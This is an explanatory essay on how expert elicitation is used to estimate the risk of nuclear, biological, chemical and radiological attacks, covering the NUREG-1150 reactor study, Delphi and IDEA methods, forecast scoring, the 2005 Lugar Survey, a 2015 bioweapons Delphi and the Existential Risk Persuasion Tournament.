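# Consulting experts in biosecurity, nuclear security and AI safety about the risk of weapons of mass destruction

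## How expert judgement is gathered and why these fields rely on it

Weapons of mass destruction (WMD) are nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons that can kill or injure very large numbers of people. Specialists also use CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, when they mean the materials as well as the weapons. Governments must decide how much to spend on preventing attacks with these weapons, and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) must decide whether a new system would make such an attack easier to carry out. Both decisions require some estimate of how likely an attack is. Attacks are so rare that counting past cases, as an insurer can do with house fires, reveals almost nothing about that likelihood, so governments and developers ask experts.

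Expert elicitation means gathering judgements, often probabilities, from experts by a planned procedure rather than an informal consultation. The organisers must define the question, choose the experts and the form of their answers, and decide beforehand how to analyse the replies. In *Elicited Expert Knowledge*, a chapter on the risk that nuclear deterrence fails, Booker calls such problems data-poor and argues that experts may be the only source of information on them for long periods. Staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, are more guarded. Their *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024) describes elicitation as a way to sort and weigh existing knowledge, and advises collecting data instead where possible.

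### What each field has to go on

Nuclear experts have one wartime use to study, the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. No state or group has used a nuclear weapon in war in the 81 years since, but that record gives only a rough idea of the annual risk, because it is consistent with values that differ by a factor of ten or more. If the risk were the same every year, the chance of 81 years without use would be 92 percent at an annual risk of 0.1 percent, 44 percent at 1 percent, and about 5 percent at 3.6 percent. The difference matters because even a 1 percent annual risk gives a 63 percent chance of at least one use within a century.

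Nuclear experts can also draw on a history of crises, accidents and false alarms, though much of it was secret for decades. Perhaps the most serious incident of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 came to light only in 2002, as Scouras recounts in *Framing the Questions*. The commander of a Soviet submarine, with American ships dropping depth charges around him, reportedly ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear-armed torpedo, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. An outside expert estimating the risk of nuclear war in 1990 did not know this. Experts also draw opposite conclusions from the events they do know about. Booker gives the example of Kenneth Waltz, who argued that deterrence works, and Scott Sagan, who used the same events to argue that it is prone to fail.

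Biosecurity experts have a few more cases to study. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella on restaurant salad bars and made 751 people ill, none fatally. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to use botulinum toxin and anthrax in the early 1990s and failed; its deadly attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 used sarin, a chemical agent. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001. Several states ran biological weapons programmes, of which the Soviet Union's was the largest, and an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979 killed more than 60 people. The field worries most about the deliberate release of a disease that then spreads from person to person around the world, and none of these cases was such an event. The failures are also hard to interpret. Aum's may show that the work is difficult, or only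 that Aum lacked people whom another group might find. Some details that would help settle this are classified, and others are information hazards, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if shared.

For AI, nearly the reverse is true, with plentiful test results but a short history of harm. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) drew on three published tests for hacking ability alone, one of which includes scores for 23 AI agents on 1,507 software vulnerabilities. Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon to an AI system's help. To estimate the chance of an attack from test scores, someone must judge who would try, what they could already do unaided and which obstacles would remain. AI researchers have no special knowledge of most of this, so studies of AI and weapons also recruit biologists and security specialists.

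### The steps of an elicitation, and the reactor study that set the pattern

The procedure that many later guides follow was developed in reactor safety. In 1975 the NRC published its first study of the chances and consequences of severe reactor accidents, which a review committee criticised. Its successor, *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually known by its report number, NUREG-1150, estimated the risk of severe accidents at five American nuclear power plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* traces the NRC's later method to the criticism of the first study and to a second committee's comments on the successor. Ralph Keeney and Detlof von Winterfeldt write in *Eliciting probabilities from experts in complex technical problems* (1991) that the NUREG-1150 project began by questioning mainly in-house experts and its own staff, which peer reviewers strongly criticised. The second attempt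 drew about 1,000 probability distributions (ranges of possible values with a probability attached to each part of the range) from about 40 experts at universities, consulting firms and national laboratories. Lorenz and Fritz put the number of experts at several hundred, which cannot be right for the panels, because there were only seven, with 3 to 10 members each.

An elicitation begins with a definition of the event. The NUREG-1150 analysts chose quantities that mattered to the overall risk, were very uncertain and lacked accepted data, such as the pressure at which a containment building would fail. The panels could add or drop items. Events involving weapons need a more careful definition. Scouras defines nuclear use as the detonation of one or more nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, by intent or by accident, excluding tests. He also insists on a time frame, because a likelihood has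 no meaning without one. Booker shows that loose wording can hide disagreement. Two experts may both call nuclear use within ten years likely when one is thinking of terrorists and the other of a war between states, and each considers the other's scenario improbable.

Next the organisers choose the panel. For NUREG-1150, they chose people with recognised expertise, shown for instance by their publications, and every panel mixed members from industry, academia, and the NRC and its contractors. *Branch Technical Position on the Use of Expert Elicitation* (Kotra, Lee and colleagues, 1996), the NRC's later guidance for nuclear-waste studies, divides the work into nine steps. It adds two supporting roles, a specialist in probability who runs the questioning and a generalist who knows what the answers are for. Kotra, Lee and colleagues also want experts who disclose conflicts of interest and let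 the organisers publish their names beside their estimates, whereas NUREG-1150 had allowed its experts complete anonymity. Named estimates are easier to challenge, but a weapons specialist at a government laboratory may speak more freely without a name attached.

The experts are then trained, mainly to counter overconfidence. When experts give a range that they are 90 percent sure contains the right answer, they tend to make it too narrow, by as much as a factor of two or three according to Booker. The NUREG-1150 trainers explained this tendency and had the experts practise on almanac questions with known answers.

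The experts then prepare their estimates and give them in private, with reasons. In NUREG-1150 they had between one and four months to search for data and run calculations. At a final meeting each explained his or her methods to the panel, but the organisers kept the numbers themselves out of the discussion, because people in a group drift towards one another without noticing. Afterwards two analysts, one trained in elicitation and one familiar with the engineering, interviewed the experts, nearly always one at a time. The project staff encouraged them to break each question into parts. Nobody had to state the risk from a whole reactor. The analysts calculated that by multiplying along a chain of events and adding up all the chains:

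Risk = Σ f(event) × P(damage | event) × P(course | damage) × P(release | course) × harm(release)

Here f is how often per year something goes wrong at the start, and each P is the conditional probability of one stage, given that the stage before it has happened. The analysts ran the calculation about 200 times for most of the plants, each time with different values drawn from the distributions, which gave a spread of results instead of a single figure.

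After giving their first estimates, experts receive feedback and can revise them. In NUREG-1150, each expert received a write-up of his or her own judgement to correct. Other procedures also show each expert what the rest of the panel thought before asking for a second estimate. Kotra and colleagues ask for a record of the reason for every change, so that a later reader can tell whether a new argument or a wish to conform prompted it.

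The last steps are aggregation, which means combining several people's estimates into one, and writing the report. NUREG-1150 gave every expert equal weight, but there are other rules, and the choice can greatly affect the result. Kotra and colleagues describe two large studies from the 1980s of earthquake hazard at reactors in the eastern United States, one by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and one for the power industry. Both relied on experts and essentially the same data, but their results differed significantly, and reviewers generally attributed the difference to how each study had combined its experts' answers. Readers given only a combined figure would not have seen this, which is a good reason to report the individual answers and their spread as well. For nuclear deterrence, Booker would go further and give the decision-maker all the answers without attempting consensus.

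A panel on terrorism can follow the same steps as the NUREG-1150 reactor study, but it has much less evidence to reason from. The NUREG-1150 experts had plant data and detailed computer simulations of accidents, and they extrapolated from experiments and past accidents. The parts of a reactor are also connected in known ways, so it is fairly easy to diagram what can fail and in what order. Booker points out that human behaviour is harder to break down in this way. Engineers can also calculate and partly test the strength of a containment wall, and publishing the result does not change the wall, whereas a terrorist group can change its target when it learns of a new defence.

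### Surveys, Delphi studies, IDEA, tournaments and conferences

Few studies of WMD risk follow the whole reactor procedure, which is slow and expensive. Most use one of five formats, or a mixture of them.

| Format | How people answer | Contact between them | What comes out | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open survey | Once, each alone | None | The spread of opinion at one moment | People read the question differently and nobody asks for their reasons |
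| Delphi study | Anonymously, over several rounds | A written summary of answers and reasons between rounds | Revised estimates and a record of the arguments | Takes months; answers may converge from conformity |
| IDEA protocol | Twice, each time alone | Discussion between the two estimates | Final estimates, combined mathematically | A persuasive speaker can sway the group |
| Forecasting tournament | On many questions, often with updates | From none to full teamwork | Forecasts that organisers score once the outcomes are known | Works best for questions that resolve soon |
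| Conference | In open debate | Face to face, under their own names | Priorities, statements, recommendations | Reputation carries weight; numbers are rare |

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts receive briefing material and write down their estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary, including the arguments for unusually high and low answers, and the experts then revise their estimates. Lorenz and Fritz cite a figure of three to four months for a study with three rounds. Anonymity stops junior members from deferring to famous ones, but people can still move towards the middle because it looks safe, so it is worth reading the panel's reasons before taking its agreement as evidence.

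In the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), experts look into a question and make estimates alone, discuss it, and then estimate again in private. The organisers combine the second estimates mathematically. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used this procedure to pick out emerging issues in biology. Participants submitted candidate issues, scored them anonymously, discussed them at a workshop and scored them again. The organisers used the discussion to make sure that everyone understood the terms in the same way, and did not seek consensus. The best evidence for the protocol comes from outside security. *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Walshe and colleagues, 2018) tested it in natural resource management and found that a group's pooled judgement almost always beat that of its individual members, and that discussion improved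 both. The study does not show whether the same gain appears where experts know far less.

Open surveys are the cheapest format and the easiest to repeat, and they can reach far more people than a series of interviews. Booker ranks postal questionnaires last among elicitation settings because they give organisers the least chance to learn how respondents were thinking. Tournaments are the only format that requires scoring. They have also produced a new kind of participant, the superforecaster, a generalist with a record of accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments. Studies often compare superforecasters with domain experts, who specialise in the field a question concerns.

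### Calibration and scoring

When an event can happen only once, Booker explains an expert's probability for it as a bet, since it cannot be a frequency. An expert who puts the chance of a terrorist attack within three months at 90 percent should be willing to stake 90 cents to receive a dollar if the attack happens, and equally willing to stake 10 cents to receive a dollar if it does not.

One such bet shows very little about the person who makes it, so forecasters are better judged on many. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 10 percent to each of 20 events, and two of them happen. Her calibration on this small set is perfect, because two in 20 is 10 percent. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened,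 0 if it did not) and averages the result over all the questions. Lower scores are better, and hers is (2 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1²) / 20 = 0.09. Someone who answered 50 percent every time would score 0.25. A colleague who gave 60 percent to the two events that happened and 5 percent to the other 18 would score about 0.018. His calibration on this set is worse than hers, since all of his 60 percent events happened and none of his 5 percent events did, but he could tell the likely events from the unlikely ones, which also lowers the score.

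Scoring forecasts against outcomes does little to distinguish good forecasters from bad ones when the events are rare. If one expert puts the chance of an attack next year at 1 percent and another at 0.1 percent, and no attack comes, their Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001, where 0 is perfect. The result barely helps to decide which expert was right, although a government might spend very different sums on the two risks.

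One remedy is to have experts also estimate quantities that the researchers already know, and to give more weight in the final result to those who do well. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour* describes this protocol, named after the mathematician Roger Cooke, among other leading ones. Booker doubts that it suits nuclear deterrence. She argues that practice improves calibration only when feedback is immediate, frequent and relevant, as it is in weather forecasting and few other fields. Her objection is stronger against the claim that training makes deterrence experts accurate than against using test questions to find people who are badly overconfident. Someone who misjudges his own certainty on checkable questions in his field has given some reason to doubt his other judgements.

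Lorenz and Fritz distinguish forecasts of events, which can eventually be checked, from estimates such as the probability that an attacker of given skill breaks through a given defence. Such an estimate depends on its assumptions, and a single success or failure is compatible with almost any value. They tried to address this problem by using panels of language models to play the part of experts. They first tested the panels on a similar quantity that they could check, the scores of AI agents on hacking tests. The estimates from the two most advanced models were off by about 5 or 6 percentage points on average. The ranges that the simulated experts gave as plausible contained the true value in only 39 to 80 percent of cases, depending on the test. Good results on checkable questions make an estimator more credible on uncheckable ones, but do not prove that its estimates there are correct.

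### Probabilities, rankings and recommendations

Experts may answer with a probability, a ranking or a recommendation, and readers can easily mistake one for another. A probability can be compared with other probabilities and sometimes with events. A ranking gives only an order. If a panel places an engineered pandemic above a radiological bomb, the ranking does not show whether the panel thinks the pandemic is twice as likely or a hundred times as likely, or whether it ranked by likelihood or by number of deaths. The Doomsday Clock of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which has shown the danger to the world as minutes to midnight since 1947, has the same defect, although it looks numerical. Scouras observes that nobody has defined its scale, so no one can tell whether ten minutes to midnight means half the probability of five. A recommendation, such as that laboratories should screen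 orders for synthetic DNA, is further still from a probability because it includes views about costs and about what matters, so two experts who agree on the risk can disagree on the measure.

Booker advises against asking experts for probabilities unless they are used to them, and prefers odds, rankings or comparisons. People have trouble distinguishing one chance in a million from one in ten million, and they often break the rules of probability, for instance by giving an event a 5 percent chance and later its absence 90 percent. Her advice is psychologically sound, but it leaves decision-makers without a number, and some current decisions about AI require one.

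Three terms recur in those decisions. Uplift is the increase in what a person can do with an AI system over what they could do without it. In a study of cyberattacks by Murray and colleagues, which Lorenz and Fritz reproduced, experts estimated how likely an attempt to develop malware was to succeed with an AI system's help, given a 25 percent chance of success without it. An expert who answered 40 percent would be estimating an uplift of 15 percentage points. A capability threshold is a described ability that triggers stronger safeguards once an AI system reaches it, such as the ability to give someone with basic training in biology substantial help towards a weapon. Testers can check for the ability without estimating how many people would misuse it.

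A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm or probability above which a risk is judged unacceptable, so using one requires an estimate. It is often a limit on expected harm, which is the probability or frequency of an event multiplied by the harm it would do. Scouras objects to multiplying probability by harm for nuclear war. A 10 percent chance of 1,000 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of 10 million deaths both come to 100 expected deaths, but a government would prepare for them quite differently.

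## Two surveys of weapons experts: the Lugar Survey of 2005 and the bioweapons Delphi of 2015

In late 2004 and early 2005 Richard Lugar, the Republican chairman of the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee, sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in weapons proliferation and national security. He hoped for at least 50 replies and received 85. It was an open survey, and Lugar did not ask respondents to give reasons for their answers about risk. Writers on terrorism still quoted its percentages more than a decade later.

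Lugar and Senator Sam Nunn had written the 1991 law under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and Lugar used *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) to promote extending that work to other countries. He warned that the survey was not "meant to be a scientific poll of the entire national security community". The participants included Nunn, two former defence secretaries, a former head of the CIA and the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who had won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. Lugar tried to balance left and right, sent forms to several dozen experts abroad and left out officials then serving in the administration. He named the participants but did not reveal who had given which answer.

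### The questions and the answers

Eight questions began with the words "In your opinion, what is the probability". They covered four kinds of attack, each over the next five years and the next ten years. Between 79 and 83 people answered each question.

| Attack | The event, in the survey's words | Five years: median / mean | Ten years: median / mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | "an attack involving a nuclear explosion occurring somewhere in the world" | 10% / 16.4% | 20% / 29.2% |
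| Biological | "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 10% / 19.7% | 20% / 32.6% |
| Chemical | "a major chemical weapons terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" | 15% / 20.1% | 15% / 30.5% |
| Radiological | a terrorist attack with a "radiological dispersal device", or dirty bomb, that "affects a major portion of a city" | 25% / 27.1% | 40% / 39.8% |

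The nuclear question covers an attack by anyone, while the other three cover only attacks by terrorists. That difference later determined the outcome of one of the forecasts.

The experts disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Six of the 82 who answered the five-year nuclear question put the risk at or near zero, and nine put it at 50 percent or more. Over ten years, answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent for every kind of attack, and four people regarded a nuclear attack as certain. Nine experts put the risk of a dirty bomb attack within ten years at 3 percent or less, and nine put it at 80 percent or more. The means for nuclear, biological and chemical attack are well above the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

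The table's ten-year median for chemical risk, 15 percent, is probably a mistake. It is the same as the five-year median, although the mean rises by half. In *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, a study for the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024) counted the answers in the original charts. They found that only 35 of the 80 experts put the ten-year chemical risk below 20 percent, so the median must have been at least 20 percent.

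### The combined figure of 70 percent

The survey had no question about the overall chance of a WMD attack, but Lugar wrote that the combined risk was "as high as 50%" over five years and "as much as 70%" over ten. He acknowledged that the four risks are not independent and that a formula for independent risks would therefore be wrong, but he did not explain where his figures came from.

Booker and colleagues report that no combination of the means or medians yields 50 and 70 percent, and they suggest that Lugar may have read the figures off the charts. But combining the medians as if the four types of attack were independent comes close. The chance of at least one attack over five years is 1 − (0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.75), or 48 percent. Over ten years it is 67 percent, or 69 percent if the chemical median was really 20. Lugar or his staff may have used the formula he warned against and rounded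 the results.

The means give a higher number. If the four kinds of attack are independent, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (0.708 × 0.674 × 0.695 × 0.60) ≈ 0.80

where each figure in the brackets is the chance that one kind of attack does not happen. Without the assumption of independence, the four means allow anything from 40 to 100 percent. The combined risk cannot be lower than the largest single risk, which is 40 percent for a dirty bomb, and it equals 40 percent if the other attacks occur only in futures that also contain a dirty bomb. At the other extreme, each attack might tend to happen only where the others do not. The four risks add up to 132 percent, more than enough to cover every possible future, so the total could reach 100.

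The lower half of that range is more plausible. A group able to obtain one kind of weapon may well obtain another, and lax security or a large war would raise several of the risks together. Because the risks are linked in these ways, the combined figure is below 80 percent. Both 55 and 70 percent are reasonable guesses.

Averaging the experts' estimates before combining the risks introduces a separate error. Suppose one expert gives all four attacks a probability of zero and another gives each 60 percent. The mean for each attack is 30 percent, and treating the attacks as independent gives a combined risk of 76 percent. Combining each expert's own estimates first gives zero for one and 97 percent for the other, an average of about 49 percent. The Lugar panel probably included both general pessimists and general optimists, so the 80 percent figure is likely to be too high for this reason as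 well. Asking each expert for the chance of any such attack would have avoided the problem.

### The forecasts and what happened

When the ten-year period ended in early 2015, nobody had used a nuclear weapon, no terrorists had killed large numbers of people with a disease or toxin, and no dirty bomb had contaminated a city. Booker and colleagues write that none of the attacks in the survey had occurred by 2024.

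For chemical attack, that verdict depends on the word "terrorist". In August 2013 rockets filled with sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus, and Western governments held the Syrian government responsible. This major chemical attack with numerous fatalities fell well within the ten years, and it would have counted if the chemical question had covered any attacker, as the nuclear one did. Other recent cases also involved states. A Hoover Institution paper on biosecurity lists Russia, North Korea and Syria as having used banned chemical agents against dissidents. Insurgents in Iraq set off vehicle bombs carrying chlorine in 2006 and 2007, and people died, but apparently most of them from the blast. Lugar's wording leaves unclear whether such a bomb counts.

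North Korea tested a nuclear device in October 2006, the first of its six tests. The test does not fulfil the forecast of a nuclear attack, but it affects three other questions, in which experts estimated how many nations "that do not currently possess a working nuclear weapon" would join the nuclear club. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty. North Korea had announced in February 2005, around the time of the survey, that it already had nuclear weapons, so experts could reasonably disagree about whether it would be a new member. No other country had tested or declared a nuclear weapon by the end of the twenty-year period in 2025. The correct answer to all three questions is therefore one or zero, depending on whether North Korea counts as a new member.

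Of the 63 experts who answered the twenty-year question, only three predicted fewer than two new nuclear states, so at least 60 forecasts were too high. This is the clearest failure in the survey, because each expert gave a number that can be checked against events. It is less damning than 60 separate errors would be, since many of the forecasts may have relied on the same chain of events. One participant expected Iran's programme to speed up similar efforts in Egypt, Syria, Saudi Arabia and Algeria. If Iran did not go first, a forecast based on this reasoning would be wrong about the other four as well. Prevention may also explain part of the overestimate. Israel bombed a suspected Syrian reactor in 2007, and a 2015 agreement limited Iran's nuclear work for several years.

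Michael Krepon, one of the 85 participants, wrote in Arms Control Wonk's *Experts Predict 2010 Will Be Terrible* (2009) that 2010 would have to be a gruesome year for the survey's five-year estimates to prove accurate. To explain the pessimism, he quoted the political scientist Richard Betts, who had observed that the people interested in proliferation are the people inclined to worry about it. The survey's answers on spending fit that explanation. Of 84 experts, 66 thought their country spent too little on preventing proliferation, and none thought it spent too much.

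A commission set up by the US Congress was just as gloomy. In December 2008 it predicted that a terrorist attack with a weapon of mass destruction was more likely than not by the end of 2013. According to *The bioscience revolution & the biological weapons threat*, the text of the commission's report arguably did not support this prediction.

### How much a quiet decade proves

It is tempting to conclude that the Lugar experts were wrong about nuclear attack because none took place. A comparison of two forecasters shows how weak that inference is. Suppose that one puts the risk over ten years at 2 percent and the other at 20 percent, the panel's median. The first gave a quiet decade a probability of 0.98 and the second a probability of 0.80. When the decade passes quietly, the evidence favours the first forecaster by

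0.98 / 0.80 ≈ 1.2 to 1.

A reader who began by thinking the two estimates equally credible should now give the lower one a 55 percent chance of being right. It would take about 15 such decades in a row to favour the lower estimate by 20 to 1, and the world would have to stay much the same throughout.

A decade without a nuclear attack is stronger evidence against higher forecasts. It favors the same 2 percent forecast over one of 50 percent by about 2 to 1, and over one of 97 percent by about 33 to 1. It also proves wrong the four people who regarded an attack as certain. The survey therefore identified some poor forecasters, but it can't show whether the true risk was nearer 2 percent or 20 percent.

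The four kinds of attack together provide slightly stronger evidence than each does alone. If they are independent, the panel's mean estimates imply a 20 percent chance that a decade passes with none of them, whereas someone who gave each attack a 2 percent chance would put that figure at 92 percent. The evidence then favours the low estimates by 4.6 to 1. If the attacks are as closely linked as the mean estimates allow, the figures are 60 and 98 percent, and the ratio falls to 1.6 to 1. Both calculations assume that the forecast chemical attack did not happen, which is true only under the survey's narrow wording.

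Booker and colleagues are harsher, but their reasoning here is weak. They treated the mean five-year forecasts as rates of attack and calculated the chance that 15 years would pass without an attack of a given kind. That chance was 61 percent for nuclear attack and averaged about 54 percent across the four kinds. They compare that result to a coin flip and conclude that the panel predicted poorly. But if the panel's nuclear estimate was right, 15 years without a nuclear attack was the more likely outcome, so it is little evidence against the estimate. They also compare these probabilities with the small share of experts who answered exactly zero, as if only those experts had been correct. Someone who thinks an attack is unlikely but possible should not answer zero, and is not proved wrong if none occurs.

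### The Johns Hopkins critique

The objections to the survey's design are more convincing than this scoring of the forecasts. Dan Diller, who had worked on the survey with Lugar, told Booker and colleagues that it was meant as a kind of hearing of experts whom the senator and his staff knew. A panel chosen this way cannot represent the whole field, even though nearly two thirds of those invited replied. In answer to a later question, 27 of the 85 respondents named Lugar's own programme, or one of its aims, as the world's top priority for non-proliferation. They may have been right, but a panel recruited by someone else might have named a different one.

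Nearly all the participants also answered nearly all the questions. Nobody specialises in nuclear smuggling, infectious disease, nerve agents and radioactive sources, so some answers came from well-informed people outside their own field. Booker and colleagues blame the organisers for asking people such questions and the participants for not leaving more answers blank. Readers cannot tell from the published data which answers about biological attack came from biologists and which came from diplomats.

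Much of the wording was vague. The survey did not define "major" or "numerous", so one expert may have pictured ten deaths where another pictured ten thousand. It also asked for percentages, which suited some participants badly because a chance of one in ten thousand is awkward to express on a scale from 0 to 100. The charts grouped together all answers above zero and below 10 percent, although risks of 9 percent and 0.1 percent would call for very different policies.

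Booker and colleagues also found that about 12 percent of all the answers on attacks were between 50 and 59 percent, compared with about 4 percent in each of the neighbouring ranges. They suspect that many people wrote 50, which often means "I don't know". Such answers can distort a mean considerably. On the question about a nuclear attack within ten years, 13 of the 79 answers were in that range, and they contributed at least 8 of the mean's 29 percentage points.

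Booker and colleagues reconstructed 651 individual answers from the charts and found that the kind of attack and the length of time together explained only 8 percent of the variation. Answers seem to have depended far more on who was answering than on whether the question was about anthrax within five years or a dirty bomb within ten. Lugar had not published the individual answers or asked for reasons, so Booker and colleagues could not determine what distinguished the pessimists from the other respondents.

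Some of the statistical complaints are less persuasive. For instance, Booker and colleagues argue that the survey should not have described experts as more pessimistic about nuclear attack over ten years than over five, because the two means do not differ significantly. Their test treats each mean as if about 80 people had voted yes or no, and ignores that mostly the same people answered both questions. In their own analysis of the 651 answers, which covers all four kinds of attack, the ten-year estimates are significantly higher. The two means are also reasonably consistent with each other. A risk of 16.4 percent in each of two successive five-year periods gives 30 percent over ten years, and the panel's ten-year mean was 29.2 percent.

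Most later writers cited Lugar's numbers without his caveat. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited the survey between 2005 and the middle of 2023. They classed 105 as uncritical, including 15 that raised doubts about the survey but used its figures anyway. Only 14 mentioned how widely the answers varied. One master's thesis in the citation database published by the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) gives the 50 percent figure as the view of some of the nation's leading experts. The Bellona Foundation, a Norwegian environmental group, ran a headline giving a 70 percent chance of a nuclear terrorist act in the next decade. Lugar's 70 percent referred to nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological attacks combined, and his panel's median for a nuclear attack by anyone was 20 percent. The organisers were partly responsible for how the figures were used,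 since Diller said they stressed the percentages because the press would report them. The survey had little visible effect on policy, however, and the search found no official policy document from Congress or the executive branch that cited it.

For a better study, Booker and colleagues recommend a panel that represents the whole range of views, with questions matched to each person's field. Experts should explain their reasoning and give a best estimate with a low and a high one. The organisers should plan for the misuse of their results and release the data for others to analyse. Booker and colleagues also recommend that several teams work independently, so that no single number becomes the standard citation.

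They go further and doubt that anyone should ask for five- and ten-year probabilities. They would rather ask which path to nuclear war is now the most likely and how that might change. Lugar would have learned more from such answers about why his experts disagreed, but the answers would have been harder to check. The survey's clearest error, on the number of new nuclear states, came to light only because the experts had given numbers. Asking for both the path and the probability would keep that check.

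### The bioweapons Delphi of 2015

Ten years after the Lugar Survey, a team of biosecurity and terrorism researchers used a procedure that addressed several of these objections. Their study responded to a dispute over gain-of-function research, which may make a pathogen more dangerous or better able to spread. The US government had suspended funding for such work on influenza until it could weigh the risks against the benefits. Boddie, Watson and colleagues (2015) pointed out in *Assessing the Bioweapons Threat*, published in *Science*, that analyzing the security risks first requires some idea of how likely anyone is to use biological weapons and how far legitimate research is open to misuse.

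The 2015 study surveyed 59 American experts in two rounds, using a modified Delphi method. *Assessing the Biological Threat* (Boddie 2015), a presentation to a meeting of the Biological Weapons Convention in Geneva, lists their fields, which ranged from biology, public health and veterinary medicine to counterterrorism and international security policy. The panel covered a narrower subject than Lugar's and was less international, but its members still had varied training. They estimated the likelihood of a large-scale biological attack within ten years, rated possible attackers and types of agent, and judged the chance that intelligence agencies would give a usable warning.

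After both rounds the experts still disagreed widely about the threat, but they agreed more about who might carry out an attack. They considered use by a state significantly less likely than use by terrorists or other non-state groups, and open use by a state especially unlikely. Religious extremists ranked highest, but not significantly above other non-state attackers such as violent political groups or disgruntled individuals. Lugar's panel had shown a similar pattern for nuclear weapons. Its estimates of the risk ran from 0 to 100 percent, yet 67 of the 85 experts thought terrorists were more likely than a government to carry out an attack. The shared ranking could be wrong, and the attack on Ghouta, two years before the Delphi study appeared, is a reason for caution about placing states so low.

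The feedback may have failed to bring the estimates together partly because two written rounds give panellists little chance to work out why someone else's number is so different. The phrase "large-scale" may also have meant different things to different people. But feedback can only remove disagreement that comes from misreading a question or lacking information that another panellist has. Two experts who interpret past failures such as Aum Shinrikyo's in opposite ways can read each other's reasons and both keep their original estimates. If another ten years without an attack shifts the odds between a low and a high estimate by only 1.2 to 1, a page of colleagues' comments is unlikely to shift them more.

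At least the panel did not converge out of conformity. But its disagreement meant that officials weighing the funding of influenza research could not have treated an average of the 59 answers as a shared view. It is safer to test a decision against both the low and the high estimates than to rely on the average. The disagreement matters to the decision only if the two estimates lead to different choices, in which case the officials know which dispute to investigate.

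When the team asked whether there was a "red line" that research on biological threats should not cross, 51 of the 59 experts said yes, but few of them defined it. *Expert Views on Biological Threat Characterization for the U.S. Government* (Watson, Watson and colleagues, 2017), a later paper from the same team, supported defensive research on biological threats, with continued review and oversight, and called for more discussion of where the line should be.

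## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament: specialists and forecasters in one contest

The experts in the 2015 Delphi study still disagreed widely about biological attack after two written rounds. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make forecasts more accurate, had a more mixed group argue about the risk of global disasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 80 experts and 89 superforecasters estimated the chance of such disasters by 2100, with prizes for accuracy and for arguments that their teammates found useful.

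In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist who helped to run the tournament, explains its purpose. Many people quoted the figures in the book *The Precipice*, which were the estimates of one person, the philosopher Toby Ord. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier tournaments had identified the first superforecasters, wanted many people from several fields to answer the same carefully worded questions.

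### Participants, stages and prizes

Of the experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons and 9 on climate change, and the other 15 studied long-run threats to humanity in general. To recruit them, the institute contacted organisations concerned with existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and advertised on blogs and Twitter. About 500 people applied, and analysts chose the experts based on their publications and work history. The superforecasters had earned that name by forecasting well on questions about elections, protests or the price of gold, which resolved within a year or two, so nobody knew whether their skill would extend to 2100.

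Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, with experts from all the fields mixed together, and revised their forecasts after discussion. The organisers then merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and everyone revised again. Finally, each team saw the other teams' forecasts and could update once more. The sequence resembles the IDEA protocol, but participants argued in writing on a website instead of at a workshop. They gave reasons for their forecasts and wrote more than five million words.

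Everyone estimated the main risks for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and answered a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how many countries would have nuclear weapons.

Rewarding accurate forecasts is difficult when a question resolves in 2100 and impossible if the outcome is extinction. The organisers offered prizes for questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For later dates they used reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own estimates and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say, and they earned more the closer those predictions were. Karger and others had tested this method on 1,500 members of the public with short-run questions. People rewarded for predicting superforecasters' answers did about as well as people rewarded for predicting the outcome, and both groups did better than people with no reward. Whether the method works for questions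 about 2100 is unknown. The published medians come mostly from participants' own estimates, which earned them nothing. To reward persuasion, the organisers gave cash to the participants whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

### The pathogen questions kept out of the debate

The institute asked about catastrophe and extinction caused by pathogens only in separate surveys before and after the tournament, and did not collect participants' reasons. Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, explains that discussing these questions and writing out reasons might have produced information hazards. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, says the concern came from the funders.

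The reasons behind a forecast might help someone build a weapon, even though the probability alone would not. A forecaster who thinks an engineered pandemic is likely has to explain how someone could cause one, and a contest that pays for persuasive explanations gives her a reason to be specific. A website that collected the best explanations from 169 people would be more dangerous than most of those explanations on their own.

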